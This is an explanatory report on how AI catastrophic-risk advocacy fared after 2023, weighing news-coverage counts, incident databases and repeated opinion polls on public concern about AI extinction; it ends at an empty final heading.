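# Which 2024 AI safety communication strategies kept catastrophic risk visible

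## The 2023 surge, the 2024 decline and the three strategies

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. For years, the people who debated it were mostly AI researchers and members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and made AI safety one of its priorities. The debate became front-page news in 2023. By most accounts written at the time, attention fell during 2024, and the organizations that had raised the alarm had to decide how to continue. Some campaigned in public for a halt to AI development, some lobbied governments from inside, and others presented the danger in terms of issues that officials and voters already cared about. It remains unclear whether any of these strategies kept the risk visible or whether events determined how much attention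 it received.

### How the risk reached the front pages

The AI company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two months later, about 100 million people were using it each month, according to an estimate by the bank UBS. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years, according to the technology policy think tank ITIF (2023). The chatbot built on decades of research, as MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) pointed out, but most people encountered the technology all at once. Anyone who wanted to warn about AI smarter than humans could now point to something the listener had used.

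The first warning to reach a mass audience was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It was dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories, including Elon Musk, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key developers, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. Their reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". FLI had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and a 2026 copy of the page shows 31,810, so roughly 87% of the signers signed in the first six weeks. Petition signatures bunch at the start, so the count is a poor guide to what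 the signers thought a year later.

Soon afterward, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should shut down the large clusters of chips on which companies train AI, and should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent AI researchers, left Google to speak freely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many*, reports that Hinton put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

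On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that news stories could print in full. It reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it ranks that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their worst fears and see how many others shared them. Much of the statement's influence came from its signatories, who included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies then building the most advanced systems. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leader from Meta signed. The chief executives' signatures added weight but also drew suspicion, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked the same day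 whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

Governments took up the theme in November, when the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models carry a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration also listed bias, privacy and fairness, recommended a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, and placed no legal duty on any company. Even so, an opinion writer at the University of Edinburgh described the British government as apparently "in the thrall of the doomers".

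### Contemporary verdicts on 2024

Critics use "doomer" for a person who warns that AI may end civilization, and few of those people like the word. In February 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) still presented an open contest between doomers and the investor Marc Andreessen, who champions "effective accelerationism", the belief that society does best by developing technology as fast as it can. Three months later, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* declared the contest over after Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the company. In November 2023, Sutskever had sided with the directors who fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, then changed his mind and backed Altman's return. Axios argued that his departure left nobody of influence inside OpenAI to question the policy of releasing AI quickly, and that every competitor had adopted the same policy. It added that extinction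 scenarios looked "increasingly far-fetched" to a public used to the tools' errors and limits.

People who quote the headline tend to leave out Axios's judgment that the industry had also sidelined the "ethicists", critics who warn about discrimination and misinformation, even though the dangers they described had grown. So an advocate who switched from warning about extinction to warning about present harms in 2024 was not joining a winning side. They also tend to leave out Axios's point that both groups kept some footholds in Washington.

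The economist Tyler Cowen went further that month in a Bloomberg column, reprinted by Financial Advisor (2024), that declared the AI safety movement dead. He dated its peak to the pause letter of March 2023, which in his view "got nowhere". As evidence, he cited a guidance document on AI from Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer that favored research funding and the American lead over China, a run of product releases, and record stock markets. The markets are weak evidence, since an investor who expected extinction could not collect on the bet. Cowen also named the hundreds of AI bills pending in state legislatures as the biggest obstacle to AI development, which fits poorly with his claim that the movement was dead.

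At the end of 2024, the technology news site TechCrunch argued that the technology industry had drowned out warnings about AI doom. It said the warnings had spread from San Francisco coffee shops to MSNBC, CNN and the front page of the *New York Times* in 2023, but in 2024 the industry countered them with a practical and prosperous vision of generative AI that also served its income. OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* brought this account to more readers.

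Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and a determined opponent of the AI safety movement, blamed the movement for the decline. In Techdirt's *2023*, she had described "human extinction from AI" as an extreme ideology and one of the year's most prominent trends. In the sequel, Techdirt's *2024*, she wrote that the panic peaked and then fell after safety groups overreached and provoked a backlash. One proposal, "Narrow Path", asked for a 20-year pause where FLI had asked for six months, and several groups wanted to prohibit or license models above a threshold of computing power that existing systems had already crossed. As part of that backlash, an architect of the European Union's AI Act admitted that the Act had perhaps set the bar too high, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on safety duties for developers of the largest models.

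These accounts are all impressions, since none relies on a count of news stories or a repeated poll. They agree on the direction of the change, but their disagreement about its cause matters more. If Weiss-Blatt is right, blunt warnings did harm and quieter ones would have lasted longer. If TechCrunch is right, companies with far more money drowned out the advocates. If Axios is right that people got used to flawed tools, advocates can do little except wait for better tools. One weakness in Weiss-Blatt's evidence is that the backlash she documents took place among legislators, officials and software developers, and she gives no sign that the public read or worried less about the subject.

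Two more sympathetic observers saw a mixed result. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, thought that advocates had been too ambitious for a small policy window, a short period in which a previously stuck proposal becomes possible. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024), he counted the failure of SB 1047 and the danger to President Biden's executive order on AI among the losses, and the new government AI safety institutes as the main success. *Vibe shifts*, a piece in Air Street Press, a venture capital firm's newsletter, noted that the debate had cooled, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now gave their strongest models to the British institute or its American counterpart for testing before release. It concluded that "Team Safety" had won a good deal of what it wanted.

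Declarations that AI safety was finished also turned out to be premature. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg reports that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a similar warning in September 2026, his post passed 100 million views within days. As Lichtenberg acknowledges, view counts depend on how a social network's software spreads a post, but a sixteenfold difference between two such similar messages still suggests that something other than the wording had changed.

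### The three strategies

Public campaigning means trying to influence governments or companies through the press, protest, books, advertising and social media. Examples include the pause letter and the demonstrations of PauseAI, a volunteer organization that wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development until people can do it safely and under democratic control. MIRI joined the campaigners in earnest in 2024, when it put policy and communications ahead of technical research and made a global shutdown its stated objective.

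Inside lobbying works through private briefings, staff placements, expert advice and draft bills. The Center for AI Policy sought a strict licensing regime for developers, with civil and criminal liability. Gladstone AI wrote an "Action Plan" on advanced AI under a $250,000 federal contract. The Center for AI Safety worked with the California senator Scott Wiener on SB 1047. These descriptions come from Techdirt, where Weiss-Blatt chose the harshest provisions to quote, so they show what the groups asked for more reliably than how they asked.

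Reframing means presenting the same risk in terms an audience already cares about, such as China, cyberattacks or child safety. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organization, proposed licensing for AI in a letter on addressing "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats". The Center for AI Safety also named malicious use and misinformation as immediate dangers in its press release on extinction. Other advocates led with biological weapons. Leicht calls this an attractive "political hook" but says these advocates later lost credibility, when evidence suggested that current systems posed only a limited biological threat.

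Campaigners and reframers disagree over whether reframing preserves the message. Gretta Duleba, who ran communications at MIRI, wrote that many people at other organizations privately shared her institute's view but offered "the watered-down version" in public. She thought only the full message would move governments to take measures as drastic as MIRI wanted. A national security frame adds another risk, because an audience that accepts it may conclude that its own country should build the technology first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that kind of argument in 2024, and MIRI's Rob Bensinger argued against it (Harlan, 2024, *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*).

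Few organizations kept to one strategy. FLI used all three: it published the pause letter, its president Max Tegmark spoke at a forum in the US Congress, and by Weiss-Blatt's account it persuaded the European Union to bring general-purpose AI into the AI Act. PauseAI holds protests, but it also asks every volunteer to become an amateur lobbyist who emails politicians, meets them and stays in touch, according to its *Theory of Change*. MIRI names policymakers as its main audience and addresses the public partly because elected officials want to please voters, yet it chose not to invest in protests. Comparing organizations' records therefore tells us little about the strategies, so it is better to compare particular letters, protests, briefings and bills.

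### Four meanings of "visible"

Writers reached different verdicts on 2024 partly because they were looking at different things. A risk can be visible in four senses, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

- It can be present in the news. Researchers measure this by counting articles or broadcasts, preferably as a share of all coverage of AI, which itself keeps growing.
- It can be on people's minds. The technical word is salience: how much attention an issue gets compared with other issues, unprompted. A pollster who asks an open question about the country's biggest problems is measuring salience.
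- It can worry people when a pollster raises it. This is concern, the share who say they are worried. The press release for the extinction statement cited a poll of this sort, in which 61% of Americans agreed that AI threatens humanity's future.
- It can be present in legislation. Legislative traction is how far a proposal gets: introduced, passed, signed, in force, and still in force a year later.

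Concern and salience are easy to confuse. A person can sincerely tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity and otherwise not think about it. An advocate who has only polling on concern cannot show that anyone would vote on the issue.

Heavy news coverage did not always lead to legislation, either. The pause letter got enormous coverage but did not bring about a pause. Coverage was part of the problem for SB 1047, since Weiss-Blatt could fill a collage with headlines hostile to the bill, and each would count as a mention. Inside lobbying tends to produce policy results with little publicity. By the end of 2024, companies were giving their models to safety institutes that few voters could have named, and Leicht thought the institutes had met less resistance than binding rules did. The institutes were also easier to undo, because the American one drew much of its reach from an executive order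 that the next president could revoke.

Reframing is the hardest of the three strategies to score. A law against AI-assisted cyberattacks might reduce catastrophic risk even if no legislator mentioned extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that FLI has funded 30 projects through a program for online creators, on which it planned to spend $100,000 a month, and that videos backed by safety groups do not always mention the direst forecasts. Some focus on how fast the technology is improving, or on existing systems that behave unexpectedly. Such videos may reach people whom a lecture on extinction would put off, but their view counts measure attention to AI, only some of which is attention to catastrophe.

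## What counts of news coverage show

Researchers can check the verdicts of 2024 by counting archived articles on a subject month by month and reading a sample to see how journalists treated it. Several groups have done something like this for AI. Their work documents the surge around ChatGPT well but is much less useful on the 2024 decline, mostly because of how each group chose to count.

### Search terms, outlets and shares

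For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the newspaper database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers, with a clear upturn from around 2017.

The choice of search phrase can raise or lower such a total. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 warned of "the risk of extinction" and did not use the words "existential risk", so Nerlich's search would miss a story that quoted the statement without that second phrase. Her survey of the British articles also includes a 2022 remark by the astronomer Martin Rees that people are more likely to suffer from human stupidity than from artificial intelligence. A match means that a journalist raised the subject, but the article may well have dismissed it.

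Counts also depend on which outlets are sampled. Many older studies of AI in the press drew mainly on the *New York Times*. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) argued that most people get their news from free websites, so they collected articles from 18 of the most visited English-language ones, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. They left out the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which require a subscription. Their sample is a better guide to what a casual reader saw, but it excludes the front page that TechCrunch cited to show how far the doom warnings had spread.

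The last choice is whether to measure volume or share. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles on AI in one month, and 100 of them mention extinction. In the same month a year later they publish 3,000, and 150 mention it. The number of articles that mention extinction has risen by half, but their share of AI coverage has fallen from 10% to 5%. Volume is a better measure of whether someone who follows the news will come across the idea at all, while share is a better measure of what they will associate with AI.

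TechCrunch argued that the industry drowned out the warnings in 2024. This is a claim about the warnings' share of coverage, so it could be correct even if journalists wrote as many articles about doom as before. Weiss-Blatt's rival explanation, that the panic peaked and then fell, is more convincing if the number of articles also fell.

A third base for comparison is all news on any subject. It comes closest to measuring salience, because AI competes with inflation and immigration for voters' attention. If AI takes up more of the news each year, extinction can make up a smaller share of AI coverage and still a larger share of all news. Nobody seems to have published extinction's share of all news.

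### The jump after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after it. They searched Google for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "machine learning" on each of the 18 sites, 54 searches in all, and retrieved 15,539 articles. After they removed duplicates, foreign-language pieces and pages that did not mention AI in the text, 5,846 articles about AI remained. The monthly average was 132 before the release and 842 after it. These averages amount to a little over a sixfold rise, although the paper's abstract gives the rise as tenfold.

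To see how the articles treated AI, the researchers used software that labels each sentence with "semantic frames", which are templates for types of situations, with roles to fill. The word "warning", for example, evokes a frame that has a speaker and a topic. At least one frame related to danger, risk, crime or deception appeared in 37.7% of the articles before ChatGPT and in 44.8% afterward, and the warning frame became up to three times as common relative to the others.

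Articles with a danger frame rose from about 50 a month to about 377. If the share of AI articles with that frame had stayed at 37.7%, the number would still have reached about 317, so by this rough estimate most of the increase came from growth in the total number of AI articles.

The tone also darkened. Two people independently read 400 sentences that contained a danger frame, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. The researchers attribute much of the increase to specific abuses such as AI-assisted fraud. Broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% in one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% in the other's. That category is the study's closest measure of catastrophic risk, but it also includes vague references to "AI dangers".

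The study does not establish who caused the change. It covers articles only up to 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, and its second half includes the chatbot's release, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation. A monthly breakdown of the warning frame might have separated their effects. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles dated from the first six months, and the Indian sites had barely covered AI before the release, so some of the darker tone could come from a change in which publications were in the sample. Ryazanov and colleagues caution that they did not establish causes, and they suspect that Google favors recent articles, which would exaggerate the rise in volume.

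### Where existential risk ranks among AI risks

Two 2025 studies by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos extend into the period of the supposed decline. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* examines English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GDELT, a project that monitors news around the world, to find articles that matched any of 41 keywords related to AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* uses much the same method and the same dates for the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. In both studies, the final sample was much smaller than the initial one.

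| Stage | 27 countries | Six countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links to articles found | 1,218,058 | 921,057 |
| Left after filtering for established news outlets | 235,636 | 178,172 |
| Left after requiring a rating of the outlet's politics | 163,314 | step not used |
| Articles whose text the researchers could retrieve | 42,853 | 31,252 |
| Articles that a language model classed as describing an effect of AI | 32,439 | 20,935 |

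Paywalls and dead links caused the largest avoidable loss of articles, so both samples lean toward free news sites, much as the ChatGPT study does. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, sorted the articles fairly well. On 300 articles that the researchers had labeled by hand, it scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

In the 27-country study, the researchers then had the model summarize each negative effect it found, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. They grouped the effects into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks. Existential risks ranked fifth over a period that includes the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, so extinction was probably a minority subject within coverage of AI's harms even when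 alarm was highest.

However, the ranking depends on how the categories are defined. Environmental risk came last among the 27 countries, but "Socioeconomic & Environmental" risks were the most common category in the six-country study, which used a classification from MIT. Merging two subjects can move a risk from the bottom of the list to the top. The count for an "existential" category also depends on how articles are sorted, since one about an AI-designed pathogen could belong under misuse.

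The six-country study also found a political split in the United States. Right-leaning outlets emphasized malicious actors and misuse most, while left-leaning outlets emphasized socioeconomic and environmental harm. Loss of control was not the leading subject on either side, so advocates who wanted steady coverage of it had no obvious partisan outlets to turn to.

The main drawback of both studies for the dispute over 2024 is that their headline rankings pool 34 months of coverage. The pooled ranking would look the same whether existential risk was prominent in mid-2023 and nearly absent a year later or moderately common throughout. The news articles in the studies are dated, so somebody could split the rankings by month.

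### Substitutes for the missing series

There seem to be no monthly counts of articles on extinction or loss of control for 2024 and 2025, and no published series of Google searches or page views on those subjects. There are scattered signs, such as falling press demand for MIRI's spokespeople, and data series on related measures.

A rise in Google searches for "AI" would be compatible with more fear of the technology, less fear or none. Ryazanov and colleagues plotted searches for "AI" and "ChatGPT" from October 2021 to October 2023, and interest jumped after ChatGPT's release, as did the number of articles. But the tool they used, Google Trends, reports relative interest rather than numbers of searches, and someone who types "AI" may simply be looking for a chatbot.

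Databases of AI incidents extend beyond 2025. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the largest. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system led to harm, and a hazard as one in which a system could plausibly do so. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that report the same event. Language models then sort the groups that concern AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and check each classification against the individual articles.

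According to a short notice in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention, but their share of all AI news has fallen.

The size of the growth is harder to establish. According to a press summary of the OECD's 2026 paper on these data, monthly incidents rose from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025. The OECD's own summary of the paper gives no monthly totals, so both figures are provisional. The 2025 figure fits the methodology page's estimate of around 10 incidents or hazards a day out of about 1,000 AI events. But the same page gives an average of 30 a day, and the monitor's total rose from about 14,857 in mid-May 2026 to about 16,379 in mid-July, or roughly 25 a day. Some of those additions may be old events, because the OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying earlier entries. Because incidents and hazards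 make up only 1% to 3% of AI events, a change in the classifier could move their share as much as a real trend would.

The monitor has two further defects as a stand-in for coverage of catastrophe. It counts events rather than articles, so a story adds one entry whether one newspaper carries it or 500 do. The extinction statement would therefore count no more than a local scam. Its labels are also inconsistent. Among the entries for 13 May 2026, both a German security official's warning about Anthropic's Mythos model and a $5 billion funding round for the weapons maker Anduril were labelled hazards, while a Brazilian bank's system for blocking fraudulent phone calls was labelled an incident.

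The AI Incident Database, to which members of the public submit news reports, is far more selective. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) gives its 2025 total as 346, whereas 10 a day at the OECD would be about 3,650 a year. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that the database's count rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the 2025 count had passed 2024's by October. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that part of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Atherton's own work also affects the total, since the 109 entries added between February and April 2026 include older events that the database had missed, especially ones from the non-English press (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

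*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives a general reason to distrust such totals. If reported harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, reporting may have improved, or twice as many people may be using the systems. Only a count of how often people use the systems could distinguish these cases, and nobody has one outside a few fields such as self-driving cars. Dividing by the number of AI news stories, as the OECD does, leaves the rate of harm unknown, but it measures attention, which is what matters for visibility.

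The databases are more informative about which harms journalists turned to. Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while those involving malicious use, mostly scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. Reports of people harmed by their interactions with chatbots also rose. A language model classified the incidents, and its developers have not fully validated it. If the classification is roughly right, coverage was growing for advocates who switched from extinction to scams and shrinking for those who switched to algorithmic bias.

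### Coverage that comes and goes

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Some themes gained share over time, others lost it, and a third group had intermittent coverage that rose around events and then fell.

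Because coverage is intermittent, comparisons between two dates are unreliable. A comparison that starts at a peak will show a decline even if coverage is growing in the long run. Most verdicts on 2024 started from the spring of 2023, when the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement all came within about ten weeks. A comparison that started from early 2022 might have shown a gain.

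The OECD does not name extinction among its themes, but Nerlich's history of the British press suggests that coverage of it was intermittent long before ChatGPT. Cambridge academics drew media attention to existential risk in 2012 by founding a research center on the subject. In 2014 the film *Transcendence* prompted Stephen Hawking and three other scientists to write an article for *The Independent*. Coverage rose again with Musk's warnings and with open letters on autonomous weapons in 2015 and 2017. Advocates created several of these occasions, and a Hollywood film prompted at least one. Advocates could therefore have had some influence even though coverage was intermittent. The same question of influence arises for the peaks of 2025, when outside events and organized campaigns again overlapped.

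## What repeated polls show

Newspapers can drop a subject that their readers still worry about, so article counts don't show how the public felt in 2024. Measuring a change in opinion requires asking similar groups of people the same question more than once. The statistics site Our World in Data notes that comparable data on AI are rare because most surveys capture a single moment. Three organizations have repeated their questions for long enough to cover the supposed decline. Together, their polls show that Americans' general unease about AI held steady or grew in 2024, while their concern about extinction fell and later recovered.

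### Concern about extinction

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. The first reading comes from *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a YouGov poll of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the date on the pause letter. The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned, and the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society, which many of the same surveys also asked about.

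| Survey dates | People surveyed | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect a negative effect on society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | – |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 46% | – |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | – |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 citizens | 39% | 42% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 citizens | 36% | 34% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 citizens | 37% | 40% |
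| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 43% | 47% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 45% | 46% |

Comparing only the first poll, from April 2023, with the one from June 2025 shows a fall of three points, from 46% to 43%. Random sampling alone produces differences between polls. The standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people surveyed. For June 2025, that is √(0.43 × 0.57 / 1,112), or about 1.5 points, and for the much larger April 2023 poll it is about 0.35 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is still about 1.5 points. Analysts usually attribute a difference to more than chance only if it exceeds about twice its standard error, which here is 3 points, so the fall is right at the threshold.

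In practice the test is harder to pass because pollsters weight their samples, counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the total matches the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. Weighting makes a sample less precise. YouGov (2025) gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the June survey, whereas a simple random sample of 1,112 people would have a margin of about 3. The survey was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 600 people. If the first poll lost as much precision, the standard error of the difference rises to about 2.1 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more roughly 15% of the time. Rounding adds a little more doubt, since the gap before rounding could be anywhere from two to four points.

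The polls in between show more clearly that concern fell and then recovered. It was 43% in YouGov's poll of November 2023, 39% in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and 37% in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), conducted in March 2025. The fall from 46% to 37% is more than four times its standard error, even after weighting. The recovery to 43% by the end of June 2025 is less certain on its own, because chance would produce a six-point change about 3% of the time. But the figure was 45% in the newest survey, YouGov's *AI* (2026), so a lucky sample in June is an unlikely explanation. The unconcerned outnumbered the concerned by 49% to 37% in March 2025, but a year later the concerned were ahead by 45% to 38%.

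The December 2024 survey needs more caution than the others. MarketingProfs, a publication for marketers, reports that 36% of respondents were concerned about extinction and 72% were not concerned about losing their jobs or hours to AI, so at most 28% were concerned about their jobs or hours. In YouGov's other surveys, the share of employed people with that concern was almost flat, at 35% in July 2023 and March 2024, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026. The December respondents therefore seem to have been unusually unconcerned about AI in general. The dip in concern about extinction does not depend on them, since the March 2024 and March 2025 figures are both well below the 2023 level. Because concern about jobs was flat in the other surveys, a gradual change in who joins YouGov's panel is a poor explanation for the dip.

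The December survey matters more for the question about society. YouGov described a steady rise in the share who expected a negative effect, from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March, 41% in April and 47% in June 2025. But 42% gave that answer in March 2024, so the rise from then to June 2025 is only five points, and the latest figure is 46%. Two YouGov polls can also differ by about five points in a single week. In mid-March 2024, 27% of respondents in one survey expected AI's effects on society to be positive, while YouGov's *AI and Employment* (2024), with nearly the same dates and sample size, found 32%.

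Like most assessments of 2024, the extinction series starts at the height of the alarm and has no 2022 reading for comparison. A separate YouGov tracker gives some idea of the earlier level. *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival rose ten points in 2023, after six years of tracking. By that measure, spring 2023 was a peak, and some decline afterward was likely whatever advocates did.

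### Worry about AI in general

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. It recruits its panel from randomly drawn home addresses, whereas YouGov's respondents volunteer. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in the summer of 2023, 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The 2021 question had a longer introduction that described AI as programs that learn human tasks, so its result is slightly less comparable with the later ones.

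Nearly all of the change came between December 2022 and early August 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's spread, the pause letter and the extinction statement. Pew has no reading from within those months, so its data cannot separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT. After that, Pew's figure never moved by more than two points, even though 2024 was a bad year for warnings about AI.

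*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. If fewer people thought about extinction in 2024, it was not because they were hearing less about AI.

Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charities and funders, many of them connected with effective altruism, asks people how much they worry in daily life about AI's effects on themselves and on society. In April 2023, it estimated that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all. It asked again that June and then added the question to Pulse, a large recurring survey. The first wave of *Pulse 2024* surveyed 4,890 adults between July and September 2024. The second surveyed about 5,600 between February and April 2025, when Rethink Priorities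 estimated that the share who worried little or not at all had fallen to 56%.

Rethink Priorities compares whole distributions of answers using a statistic called the probability of superiority. It is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen person from the later survey reports more worry than one from the earlier survey, so 0.5 means no change. The 2025 wave scored 0.59 against April 2023 and 0.57 against June 2023, but only 0.51 against the summer of 2024. Most of the increase therefore came between mid-2023 and mid-2024, when, by accounts from the time, alarm was fading. Rethink Priorities thought that worry might be leveling off and planned a third wave for later in 2025 to find out, but it does not seem to have published one. The closest 2026 measure of views on general harm is Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which follows its 2025 poll of the same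 title. Over that year, more Americans came to think AI does more harm than good in their daily lives and in education.

The two kinds of question therefore moved in opposite directions in 2024. Weiss-Blatt's account of a backlash included no evidence that the public worried less. YouGov's extinction series provides some, but no evidence that the backlash among legislators and developers was the cause. TechCrunch's rival explanation was that the industry had offered an attractive vision of generative AI. If that vision had won people over, Pew should have found more of them excited, but the share who were more excited than concerned was 10% in 2023, 11% in 2024 and 9% in 2026. The industry could still have drowned out the warnings without persuading anyone.

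Axios's explanation, that people got used to flawed tools and stopped believing in doom, fits the polls less well. The share of Americans who never use AI tools fell from 37% in March 2024 to 31% a year later and 26% in April 2026. Concern about extinction fell during the first part of that period and rose during the second, so growing familiarity cannot explain both. In April 2023, concern about extinction was also higher among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often (63%) than among people who never used them (37%). Age may explain part of that gap, because adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65.

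### Why concern can last without salience

People can be concerned about many issues at once. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, one respondent in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine possible causes of human extinction on its list, including an alien invasion. Salience is more limited, because people can follow only a few issues at a time and a candidate can lead with only one or two. A voter who was somewhat concerned about AI in both 2023 and 2024 would give a pollster the same answer each year, but if her rent went up in between, AI may have dropped off her list of what matters most.

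The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Of these, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. The 27% included 25% who did not rank AI as a priority. By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, so most of the 6% had some other reason to care about AI.

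This single poll result shows that salience was low in mid-2026, after concern had recovered, but not how far it fell in 2024. Nobody seems to have tracked the salience of AI extinction since 2023. The case for a collapse rests on news coverage and writers' impressions.

Polls from the spring of 2023 suggest that the gap between stated concern and active fear already existed then. In the month when YouGov found 46% concerned about extinction, Rethink Priorities estimated that 28% of adults worried about AI at least a fair amount in daily life. It also estimated that 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, and 9% within ten years. Asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Even at the peak of the alarm, a campaigner who took the 46% as a measure of active fear would have overestimated her audience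 several times.

Extinction also ranks low among worries about AI itself. In March 2025 and April 2026, YouGov asked about 15 other possible harms, although each respondent in 2026 rated only ten of them. The share who were very concerned about extinction rose from 14% to 18% but remained lower than the shares for all 15. In 2026, those shares ranged from 37% for the reinforcement of societal biases to 63% for deepfakes. Kennedy and colleagues came closest to an unprompted measure by asking people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and connections.

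The share of people who were very concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making" rose from 47% in 2025 to 57% in 2026, and the item moved into second place on YouGov's list. This version of losing human control worried three times as many people as extinction did. Respondents may have had something much smaller than a catastrophe in mind, such as a computer that rejects job applications. Still, the phrase is familiar enough to test, and experiments that show different messages to random groups could establish what people take it to mean.

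Jain and his colleagues at The Argument think the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that a crisis could then change their priorities quickly. He compares it with abortion: Americans opposed overturning *Roe v. Wade*, but polls barely showed how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Jain also says that anyone who claims to know the political consequences is lying. If he is right, advocates can do little to raise salience directly in a quiet year, but the concern they helped create may still be there when an event makes the issue urgent.

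### Objections to the polls

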